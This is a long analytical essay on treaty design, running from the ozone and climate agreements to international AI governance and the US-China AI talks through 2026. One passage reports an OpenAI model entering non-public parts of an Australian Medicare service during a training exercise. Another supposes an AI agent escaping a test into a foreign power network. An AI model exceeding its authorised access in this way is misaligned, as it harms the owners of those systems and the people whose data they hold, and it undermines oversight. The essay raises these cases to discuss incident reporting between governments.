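Koremenos takes governments' preferences as given, but a treaty can also change what a government gains by joining. Negotiators tried to do this for the ozone layer but mostly did not try to for the climate. In both cases, pollution from any country can harm the others, and each country would rather someone else paid to reduce it.

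### Why coalitions stay small

No outside authority can force a country to join or keep a treaty, so a pollution treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) built two mathematical models of such treaties. In both, the treaties achieved little when many countries shared the resource.

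Suppose there are 100 identical countries. Cutting pollution costs a country 3.5 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all of them cut, each gains 100 − 3.5 = 96.5. But no country will cut alone, because the cost of 3.5 exceeds its own benefit of 1. If all 100 are cutting, a country that quits and free-rides still gets 99 from the others and saves its own 3.5, so it ends up 2.5 better off.

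If one country quits, the other 99 would probably keep the agreement going without it, even if they had threatened to start polluting again, because each of them would lose 95.5 by carrying out the threat. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, stresses this point because some theories say that patient countries can sustain any agreement by threatening retaliation. Those theories assume that countries never renegotiate. If more than two countries are involved and they can renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible.

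In the example, a treaty lasts only if one member's exit would make the others stop too. With four members, each gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. If one left, each of the other three would pay 3.5 for a benefit of 3, so they would stop, and the country that left would get nothing. So all four stay. A fifth country will not join, because it already gets 4 for free and would get only 1.5 as a member. The treaty achieves 4 percent of the possible gains.

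If each cut gives every country a benefit of 2 instead of 1, full cooperation is worth about twice as much. But two countries are then enough to make cutting worthwhile, so the stable treaty shrinks to two members and achieves 2 percent of the possible gains. Barrett finds more generally that cooperation is often hardest when countries have the most to gain from it. Stopping free-riders then takes severe penalties, which usually hurt the countries that impose them, so nobody believes the threat.

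Barrett also thinks the compliance debate between Chayes and Chayes on one side and Downs and colleagues on the other leaves out half of the problem, because penalties for breaking the rules mean little if a country can leave. Penalties strong enough to keep countries in should also stop them from cheating, because a member has no reason to pollute more than it would outside the treaty.

### How trade can tip countries into joining

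Trade restrictions can change the result. Suppose the treaty's members trade certain goods only with each other, which leaves non-members to trade among themselves, and that each trading partner is worth 0.1 to a country. If k other countries have joined, a country gains by joining when:

0.1 × [k − (99 − k)] > 3.5 − 1

A country joins if its net trade gain, meaning the trade it gains with members minus the trade it loses with non-members, exceeds the net cost of cutting its own pollution. If 50 others have joined, the net trade gain is only 0.1 and the country stays out. If 63 have joined, the gain is 2.7 and the country joins, as does every country after it. Joining the treaty has therefore become a coordination game, although pollution is still a prisoner's dilemma.

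Negotiators can make joining early less risky by having the treaty take effect only after enough countries have ratified it. They can also reduce the number of members needed before reluctant countries will join. If a fund pays 1.5 of the cost for those countries, they will join once 55 others have. But trade restrictions won't persuade the first countries to join, so those countries need some other reason.

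Members must also be willing to give up trade with outsiders. Barrett thinks they will be if they fear leakage, the shift of production from members to non-members. Leakage makes it harder for any country to act alone, but it also gives members a reason to block imports from outside.

### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Scientists proposed in 1974 that they might destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet radiation. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential aerosols, according to the OECD. The political will to restrict CFCs therefore existed in the United States almost a decade before the 1987 Montreal Protocol.

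American companies had reason to expect more rules at home. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate threats to the ozone layer, and an environmental group had sued to force it to act. Manufacturers wanted foreign competitors to face any new rules too. In September 1986 their main lobby group dropped its opposition to international limits. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in March 1988 to stop making CFCs, after a scientific panel found that the ozone layer was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well.

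British scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, shortly after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a treaty on ozone research and cooperation. The hole alarmed the public, but scientists had not yet confirmed its cause when governments agreed to costly limits on ozone-depleting chemicals in the Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987.

The original 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave developing countries ten more years. It limited each country's consumption as well as its production, so a country could not comply by closing its factories and importing the same chemicals. It also banned trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them. Negotiators considered also banning trade in products made with CFCs but not containing them, which experts later judged impracticable.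 *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that members never had to impose the trade bans because the threat was enough.

India had planned to make and use more CFCs and at first resisted joining the Montreal Protocol, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes. China also stayed out. In 1990 the members met in London and created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer countries' costs of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

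This is the best evidence in the ozone case that treaty terms can change a government's decision. The two governments had asked for money and joined soon after getting it, though they may also have become more worried about ozone. The trade bans made the offer more attractive, because the market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined.

Barrett concludes that once the fund existed, the binding constraint was getting rich countries to pay for poorer countries' cuts, rather than to make their own. By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to the fund.

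Barrett reports that the trade threat also worked against a member. When Russia signalled in the 1990s that it would not comply, the other members implicitly threatened to restrict its trade. Donors also helped pay to close Russian CFC factories, so the threat may not have been the only reason Russia complied.

Governments strengthened the Montreal Protocol quickly, adjusting or amending it seven times by 1998. Rich countries had stopped nearly all CFC production by 1996. Members can vote to speed up cuts in chemicals the protocol already covers, and the result binds all of them without another round of ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

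Every UN member has now joined the protocol, and countries have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls. The WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst, compared with an average of 50.1 million from 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (ABC News, 2026), but NOAA (2026), the American weather and ocean agency, blames the weather and says the long-term recovery is still on track. A 2022 scientific assessment for the UN projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

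Anyone who samples the air can help check compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

### Whether the treaty or the circumstances did the work

Sceptics reply that the ozone problem was easy, so it shows little about treaty terms. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues that the United States treated the ozone treaty and the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, differently because its own costs and benefits under them were so different. His figures come from the EPA for the ozone treaty and from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto. The table gives both in billions of dollars, though the two studies used prices from different years.

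| Policy | Benefits to the United States | Costs to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol limits, United States alone | 1,363 | 21 |
| Montreal Protocol limits, all members | 3,575 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |

Most of the Montreal Protocol's benefits came from preventing skin cancer deaths, many of them decades in the future. On these figures, the United States would have gained 65 times what it spent even if no other country had acted. It therefore did not face the dilemma in the example above, where a country pays 3.5 for a benefit of 1.

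Barrett accepts that the starting conditions for the ozone treaty were "unusually favourable". Ozone loss harmed every country, and replacing CFCs cost little by comparison. The companies that made CFCs were also best placed to develop the replacements, so the treaty created a new market for them when it closed their existing one.

But Barrett thinks the ozone problem looks easy only in hindsight. In 1987, many uses of CFCs had no good replacement on sale. DuPont had cut back its research on replacements around 1980, when it saw no market for chemicals that cost more than CFCs. Under the treaty, companies could count on having customers for substitutes, which is partly why cheap ones became available.

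The EPA's figures also show why the United States wanted a treaty, since acting alone would have brought it less than 40 percent of the benefits of joint action. Political will in the United States probably explains why there was a strong protocol to join, but the trade and funding terms better explain why China and India joined.

It is also unclear how far treaty terms, rather than existing political will, explain support for the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extends the Montreal Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs replaced CFCs but are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment bans trade with non-members from 2033. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, an article by Barrett and colleagues, argues that this structure makes ratification in every country's interest, and notes the amendment's strong bipartisan support in the US Senate.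 But Congress had already ordered a similar reduction in HFCs in December 2020, almost two years before the Senate vote, and American manufacturers wanted it. The trade ban may have helped, but much of the political will existed before the vote.

### Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. It set no emissions limits for developing countries.

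On 25 July 1997, more than four months before negotiators finished the Kyoto Protocol, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. The senators opposed signing any climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries also accepted limits in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

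The vote is unusually good evidence because it came before the outcome, but it can support either side. The first condition concerns a treaty term, which suggests that a different text might have passed. But no text could satisfy both the Senate and governments' 1995 agreement in Berlin that the talks would create no new commitments for developing countries. In Putnam's terms, the win-sets did not overlap. The Montreal negotiators had solved a similar problem with later deadlines and money for poorer countries, but replacing fossil fuels costs far more than replacing CFCs. The second condition would have let senators reject even a treaty that included developing countries. Acceptable terms and political will were both lacking, and the high cost to the United States made both problems harder to fix.

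Barrett thinks that an effective climate treaty must attract enough countries, make them comply and require large cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. Improving one of the three can weaken another. For example, after the United States dropped out, Canada and Japan would ratify only if they got generous credit for carbon their forests absorbed. Granting the credit increased membership but reduced the real cuts. Russia joined with a limit far above its emissions, which had collapsed along with Soviet industry.

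Kyoto's penalties were also weak. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its own next limit, so it could demand one loose enough to cancel the penalty. Or it could miss the next limit and carry the penalty forward again. The penalty was not legally binding either, because members had not adopted the amendment needed to make it so. Members could also suspend a violator's right to trade emission permits. Barrett doubted that they would, because banning a large buyer or seller would change the price of permits and hurt countries that had complied.

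Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the WTO ruled illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start. The EU could punish the United States without hurting countries that had kept the rules, which is much harder to do under a climate treaty.

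Canada avoided Kyoto's penalties by leaving the treaty before they could apply. It had promised to cut emissions to 6 percent below their 1990 level, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30 percent above that target. It gave notice in December 2011 and left a year later. Its environment minister said that staying in would have meant spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars, mostly on permits from other countries. Barrett had warned more than a decade earlier that Kyoto might not last because its negotiators had thought so little about how to enforce it.

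Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that all 36 countries that took full part in Kyoto's first period had complied, and only nine of them had needed to buy credits. But many would have met their limits anyway, and global emissions kept rising. This is the pattern Downs and colleagues warned about, in which high compliance mainly shows that a treaty required little.

### Paris

For the Paris Agreement of December 2015, governments gave up negotiating each other's targets. Each country writes its own pledge and updates it every five years. According to Just Security, each pledge should be more ambitious than the last. Countries must submit pledges, but the agreement does not legally require them to meet the targets.

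American negotiators at the Paris climate conference wanted to avoid a Senate vote. Hours before the conference ended, they noticed that the final draft said rich countries "shall" cut emissions across their economies, which might have created a new legal duty. They had the word changed to "should", and President Obama joined the agreement on his own authority in 2016. The wording let the United States join without the political will that a binding target would have needed.

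Only Iran, Libya, Yemen and, since its withdrawal, the United States are outside the Paris Agreement, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program. But countries' pledges fall far short of the agreement's goals of keeping warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports the latest UN estimates, published in October. Global emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in other gases. If countries fully carried out their pledges, emissions would fall 11 to 15 percent by 2035, but they would have to fall 45 percent to keep peak warming to about 1.7 or 1.8°C and then bring it back to 1.5°C by 2100.

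The gap to the weaker goal of staying below 2°C is smaller. Even if countries fully carry out the pledges that depend on outside help, emissions in 2035 would be 6 billion tonnes above a path that meets this goal, according to the UN summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reports that existing commitments put the world on course for 2.6°C of warming this century.

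Emissions grew by an average of 1.7 percent a year from 1990 to 2015, and have grown by 0.8 percent a year since 2016. The Paris Agreement may deserve some credit for the slowdown, because it gave governments a regular occasion to announce new policies. But solar and wind power also grew faster than even optimistic forecasters expected, and nobody can say how much of that growth would have happened without the agreement.

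The United States left the Paris Agreement on 4 November 2020, rejoined on 19 February 2021 under President Biden, and left again on 27 January 2026. The text was the same throughout, so the changes came from American politics. The agreement's wording lets a president join without the Senate's consent, which also makes it easier for the next president to leave.

This time, President Trump is also withdrawing from the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved and which is the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), a formal notice to the convention's members. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin both. The United States sent no official delegation to the November 2026 climate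 conference in Antalya, Turkey. Volcovici (2026) reports in *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* that visiting American politicians promised the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility".

### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) asked whether tariffs could do for the climate what the trade bans did for ozone. Club members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. This simple tariff avoids having to work out the emissions from making each product.

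Nordhaus simulated the idea with 15 countries and regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, no club with ambitious cuts survived. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of a few percent brought in all or nearly all of the regions. At $100, few joined even with a 10 percent tariff. Trade penalties could therefore support a much deeper agreement than voluntary cooperation, but not one with the highest carbon price tested. Nordhaus assumed that countries would change trade law to allow the tariffs and would not retaliate.

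Barrett was less confident about retaliation. Harsher trade penalties are less believable, and countries that consider a climate treaty unfair might respond with a trade war. He preferred separate agreements for particular gases and industries. One later proposal is a treaty on aluminium, which causes about 2 percent of global emissions. Its members would switch to a cleaner production method and import aluminium only from each other.

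Governments have tried only parts of the club idea. The G7 countries set up a Climate Club in 2022 and opened it to others, but it has no common carbon price or tariff. The United States and the EU spent two years negotiating an arrangement to favour cleaner steel and aluminium, but missed their own October 2023 deadline.

The EU's carbon border charge is the most serious attempt to give other states a reason to price carbon. Since January 2026, importers of goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser have owed a charge based on the emissions from making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. Other governments can collect that money themselves by pricing carbon at home. Turkey, which sells a lot of steel to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 to create a carbon market, partly because it expected the charge. The charge mainly protects European producers from losing business to countries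 with weaker climate rules, and it is much weaker than Nordhaus's tariff because it covers only a few products.

Countries can also use trade threats to keep others out of a climate agreement. In October 2025 the United States, which has the largest market, threatened tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions against countries that supported a charge on ships' emissions. Members of the UN's shipping agency then voted to postpone a decision on the charge for a year.

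### What AI shares with ozone

Finke compares AI with the subjects of earlier treaties. Unrestricted development could threaten human survival, as with nuclear and biological weapons, and limits could mean giving up short-term economic benefits, as with environmental protection. Koonin's comparison of AI with climate change rests on the second point. AI looks least like ozone in what limits would require states to give up. The CFC limits cost the United States very little compared with what it gained, while a limit on AI could mean losing a large industry and a military advantage.

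AI has the same leakage problem that made the ozone trade bans believable. Leicht worries that a country outside an AI pause would attract chips, money and researchers. In Barrett's theory, that worry would also give members a reason to stop trading with that country. This would be practical because AI chips, like CFCs, come from a few companies.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes trade rules of this kind. States would block exports of AI chips to countries that did not meet international standards and ban imports of goods those countries made using AI. The chip rule resembles the ozone treaty's ban on trading CFCs. The import rule is closer to the ban on products made with CFCs, which experts found impracticable. An import rule could be even harder to apply to AI, because customs officers can't tell whether a company used a forbidden model to design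 a car.

Like financial blacklists, trade threats would work less well against China than against smaller countries. The United States already restricts sales of its most advanced chips to China, so it has less left to threaten. It could offer to relax those restrictions, but that would work more like the Multilateral Fund than the trade bans. Finke assumes that the great powers in an AI agreement would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. If so, the agreement would be closer to Kyoto, which Canada left without penalty.

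CFC makers could support a ban because they had substitutes to sell. The equivalent for AI companies would be a way to build systems that were just as useful and that other countries could confirm were safe. If researchers found one, the leading AI companies might want strict rules for the same reason DuPont did.

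## What states have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 governments have produced several declarations on AI, a human rights treaty, a scientific panel and a plan for a US-China incident channel. None of these restricts how anyone trains a frontier model. Negotiators have not tried trade bans or a compliance fund, because governments have never discussed in their talks who would pay for a limit or how to punish a state that broke it.

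How far talks got helps show whether disagreement over terms or a lack of political will held them back. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over the number of test-ban inspections, so they clearly disagreed about terms. If no government proposes a limit on AI, a lack of political will is the more natural explanation, although doubts about verification could also keep governments from raising the subject.

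### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to identify risks together, develop their own policies in response and support shared research. The declaration contains no limits, checks or penalties, so each government decides for itself whether it has complied. Russia did not take part. A smaller group of governments that did not include China also backed a plan to test new models before release.

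At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit. China attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, separately promised to publish their own thresholds.

This is the closest the summits have come to negotiating terms for frontier AI. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed would need a threshold of this kind to determine when a developer must pause. But governments announced no common thresholds at the Paris summit in February 2025. The organisers had dropped most discussion of risk from the agenda before governments had a specific number to accept or reject.

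About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed the Paris statement, which called for AI that is inclusive, safe and sustainable. The United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government, by contrast, thought the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address national security.

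A stronger text might have persuaded Britain to sign, but the United States would have objected to it even more. The American refusal is better evidence of missing political will than the British one, because signing would have required almost nothing of the United States.

More than 80 countries, this time including both the United States and China, endorsed the declaration from India's summit in February 2026. Its measures were voluntary and mostly concerned wider access to AI. A White House adviser told the summit that the Trump administration rejected global governance of AI, and the declaration did not commit the United States to any. About three times as many countries endorsed it as had endorsed the Bletchley declaration, but it did not include the earlier plan for shared thresholds. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

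Declarations on military AI have lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at The Hague in 2023. At a follow-up meeting in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

### The European treaty and the UN panel

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give victims a way to complain and, in some settings, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Each party reports on its own progress to a conference of the parties, which has no inspectors.

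In this case the negotiators did argue over terms. The EU wanted the treaty to cover private companies fully, while the United States and some others wanted it to apply mainly to governments. They settled on a clause that lets each party either apply the treaty's rules to companies or deal with companies by other means. The treaty also exempts national defence and most research, and lets parties leave out national security. It therefore barely affects frontier AI development, and a state could join without changing how its leading companies work.

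The Council of Europe's AI treaty takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. It opened for signature on 5 September 2024. A year later it had more than a dozen signatories, including the EU, Britain, Canada and Japan, but was not yet in force. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it. China took no part in the drafting.

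The United Nations process includes more states but asks less of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports on the evidence each year but does not recommend policies, and its mandate excludes military AI. At the first two dialogues, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, governments are to exchange views, not negotiate limits.

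The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel has no power over any country or company, but the United States objected to the UN having a role at all, and better drafting could hardly have removed that objection.

| Agreement | What governments promised | Checks | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | To identify risks together and develop their own policies | None | Russia |
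| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | To work on shared thresholds for severe risk | None | China |
| Council of Europe treaty, 2024 | To keep AI use consistent with human rights and democracy | Reports by the parties themselves | China, Russia |
| Paris statement, 2025 | To promote inclusive, safe and sustainable AI | None | United States, Britain |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | To study the evidence and meet | None | The United States later voted against the panel's members |
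| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Voluntary cooperation, mostly on access | None | Neither the United States nor China |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China also held their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. It produced no joint statement, and the Biden administration left office without a second round. The Carnegie Endowment reported that the Americans had come to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese wanted an end to export controls. The two delegations never began negotiating a limit because they had not agreed on the subject of the meeting.

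China's request might still have led to a bargain in which the United States offered more chips in return for limits on how Chinese developers used them. Neither side is known to have proposed this, so the Geneva talks do not show what China would have accepted.

An offer of advanced chips may have become less attractive to China since. By November 2026 the United States was allowing Chinese companies to buy one fairly advanced Nvidia chip, the H200, under licence. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for it and thought this was because China was trying to build its own chips. Bessent had a reason to play down the effect of American restrictions, and China might respond differently to an offer of the best chips. But if Beijing would rather be self-sufficient,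 it will not concede much in exchange for them.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrower understanding in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this, making it their clearest shared commitment on AI. It has no means of verification, and one is hard to imagine, since outsiders cannot watch how a president or a general reaches a decision. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022, so it did not have to change anything. The statement may have meant more for China, which had not publicly taken this position before.

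### Beijing and Washington, 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. AI came up, but nothing was signed, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Specialists writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* saw "uncertain promise" in the consultation channels the two governments had announced, but Fudan University considered the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

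In September, Chinese and American officials held an AI dialogue during a round of trade talks shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' arrangements for trade talks. Bessent, who led the American side on trade, also pressed for a channel for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents.

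Putting AI into the trade talks has an advantage in Putnam's terms, because officials who control tariffs can offer each other things that safety experts cannot. But it also ties the two together, so a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could easily interrupt the AI dialogue.

After the summit, each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese list appeared in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), where AI is the seventh of eight items.

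| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "By" November 2026 | "In" November 2026 |
| Incidents | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Limits or verification | None | None |

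The two lists are very similar in substance. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Chinese text used the usual term. An American reader might therefore think the dialogue covers only systems smarter than people, but neither text limits it to those.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi added that the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). This wording fits concerns about criminals and terrorists better than those about a model escaping its developer's control. The White House sentence about risks and benefits could cover either.

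The September summit "produced no major breakthroughs" (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026), although some analysts valued the smaller steps. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) notes that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails while American officials discussed them with Beijing. The talks did not fail over terms, because the two sides had set out to do very little in September and they did it.

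### What the incident channel leaves open

Several practical questions about the channel had no public answer by late November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that nobody has said who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

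In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia's government, a close ally of the United States, learned of the intrusion only in September. If the service had been Chinese, OpenAI might have called the intrusion a minor accident while Beijing suspected an attack. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche made a similar argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, saying that without shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

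A warning from another government makes an attack seem less likely only if that government is less likely to give the warning after an attack than after an accident. Suppose an American agency finds a Chinese AI agent inside a power company's network and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it is an attack. Beijing then calls to say that the agent escaped from a test. If Beijing would always call after an accident but only half the time after an attack, the chance of an attack falls to about 11 percent. It stays at 20 percent if Beijing would be equally likely to call in either case.

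The call would be more convincing if Beijing sent evidence that an attacker would not hand over, such as records of the test. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on what those records should contain and who would read them. An incident channel therefore depends on some technical cooperation, even though it is much more limited than a treaty.

Governments have written rules of this kind before. One of the two conventions that followed Chernobyl requires a state to report an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and endanger people in another country, and to give the accident's time, place and nature. A dangerous AI incident would be harder to define, but negotiators could start with a few clear cases, such as a model operating on another country's computers without permission. It therefore seems that negotiators could fill the gaps in the September texts with more work.

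### Shenzhen, November 2026

On 10 November Bessent described what the United States wanted from the next round. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, and for keeping people in control of the technology. He also said his government had no illusions about its differences with China. The Chinese summary from September had not listed testing as a subject.

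Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails on AI were needed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported the understanding but did not describe the guardrails.

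The Chinese version, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), differed. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and keep it "under human control", but presents this as his own view rather than something the two leaders agreed. The only new joint commitment in the article was to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

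The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention this. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

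If China confirms it, the military pledge would be wider than the one Biden and Xi made, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But it is weaker, because both governments put the earlier commitment in writing, while the newer one rests on an American official's description of a conversation. The pledge as Bessent worded it would also change little, since no army starts a major operation without a human decision. A rule against letting AI choose individual targets would restrict both armies much more.

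Whether the AI dialogue held its planned November session is unclear. On 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for it, and the published accounts of the Shenzhen meeting do not mention one. The leaders' conversation in Shenzhen may itself have been the "next exchange", since Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue, and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also treated the September text as a reference to Shenzhen. If so, AI shared the agenda with trade and Taiwan, and experts had little chance to compare tests.

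Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. The two governments promised in September to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither government has published a timetable for negotiating limits on AI.

Specific written offers are the most relevant sign of political will that outsiders can check in the US-China talks. Neither government has made one that would restrict its own developers. The US chip controls are costly for American sellers, but they are meant to slow China down and do not depend on anything China does in return. On the public record, the talks have not reached inspections, thresholds or penalties, so they have not failed over those terms.

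### Modest or ambitious talks

People who want these talks to succeed disagree about what the two governments should attempt. Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue for a modest technical exchange. Others want the governments to start negotiating limits.

Officials can begin modest talks without new laws or foreign inspectors. For instance, two laboratories could compare how they test whether a model helps with biological weapons, without revealing the model. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. An American demand for limits might look to Beijing like an attempt to preserve the American lead, and could end the talks before either side learned anything.

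There is also a case for regular contact before it is urgent. In September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". Officials who already know their counterparts should find it easier to judge whether a warning is genuine.

Those who want limits answer that time is short and that modest talks can replace harder ones. A leader who has announced a dialogue can claim to be addressing the danger without restraining anyone. The talks could also continue for years while training runs get larger. If two countries are in the prisoner's dilemma that Abraham and colleagues describe, sharing test methods does not remove either side's reason to accelerate.

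But exchanging evidence might change their estimates of the danger. In the earlier RAND example, Beijing would have been willing to hold back if it trusted Washington to do the same and its estimate of the harm from a catastrophe rose from 10 to above 16. Alarming results from Chinese scientists' own tests could plausibly raise it that far. Reassuring results could lower Washington's estimate from 25, so people who want limits cannot count on an exchange of evidence to help them.

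The two sides are closer on the first step than on the goal. MIRI wants a halt, but its plan begins with secure channels and joint tests of verification methods. Wagman wants developers to slow down when agreed warning signs appear, and two countries cannot agree on a warning sign until they measure it in the same way. A technical exchange could establish that common measure. The main disagreement is whether the officials involved should know from the start that they are preparing for limits.

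If experts were told that their work was meant to prepare for an agreement, laboratories might hide results that would count against them later, and hawks in both capitals would object sooner. But without that purpose, experts could spend years comparing tests that would be useless for enforcing an agreement. As a compromise, they could work on questions governments would have to settle in any agreement, such as how to define an incident or measure a training run, without their governments committing to sign one.

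### Whether weak agreements lead to strong ones

The case for modest talks is strongest if small agreements tend to grow. If they are growing, a later agreement should contain something governments had earlier refused, not just more signatures.

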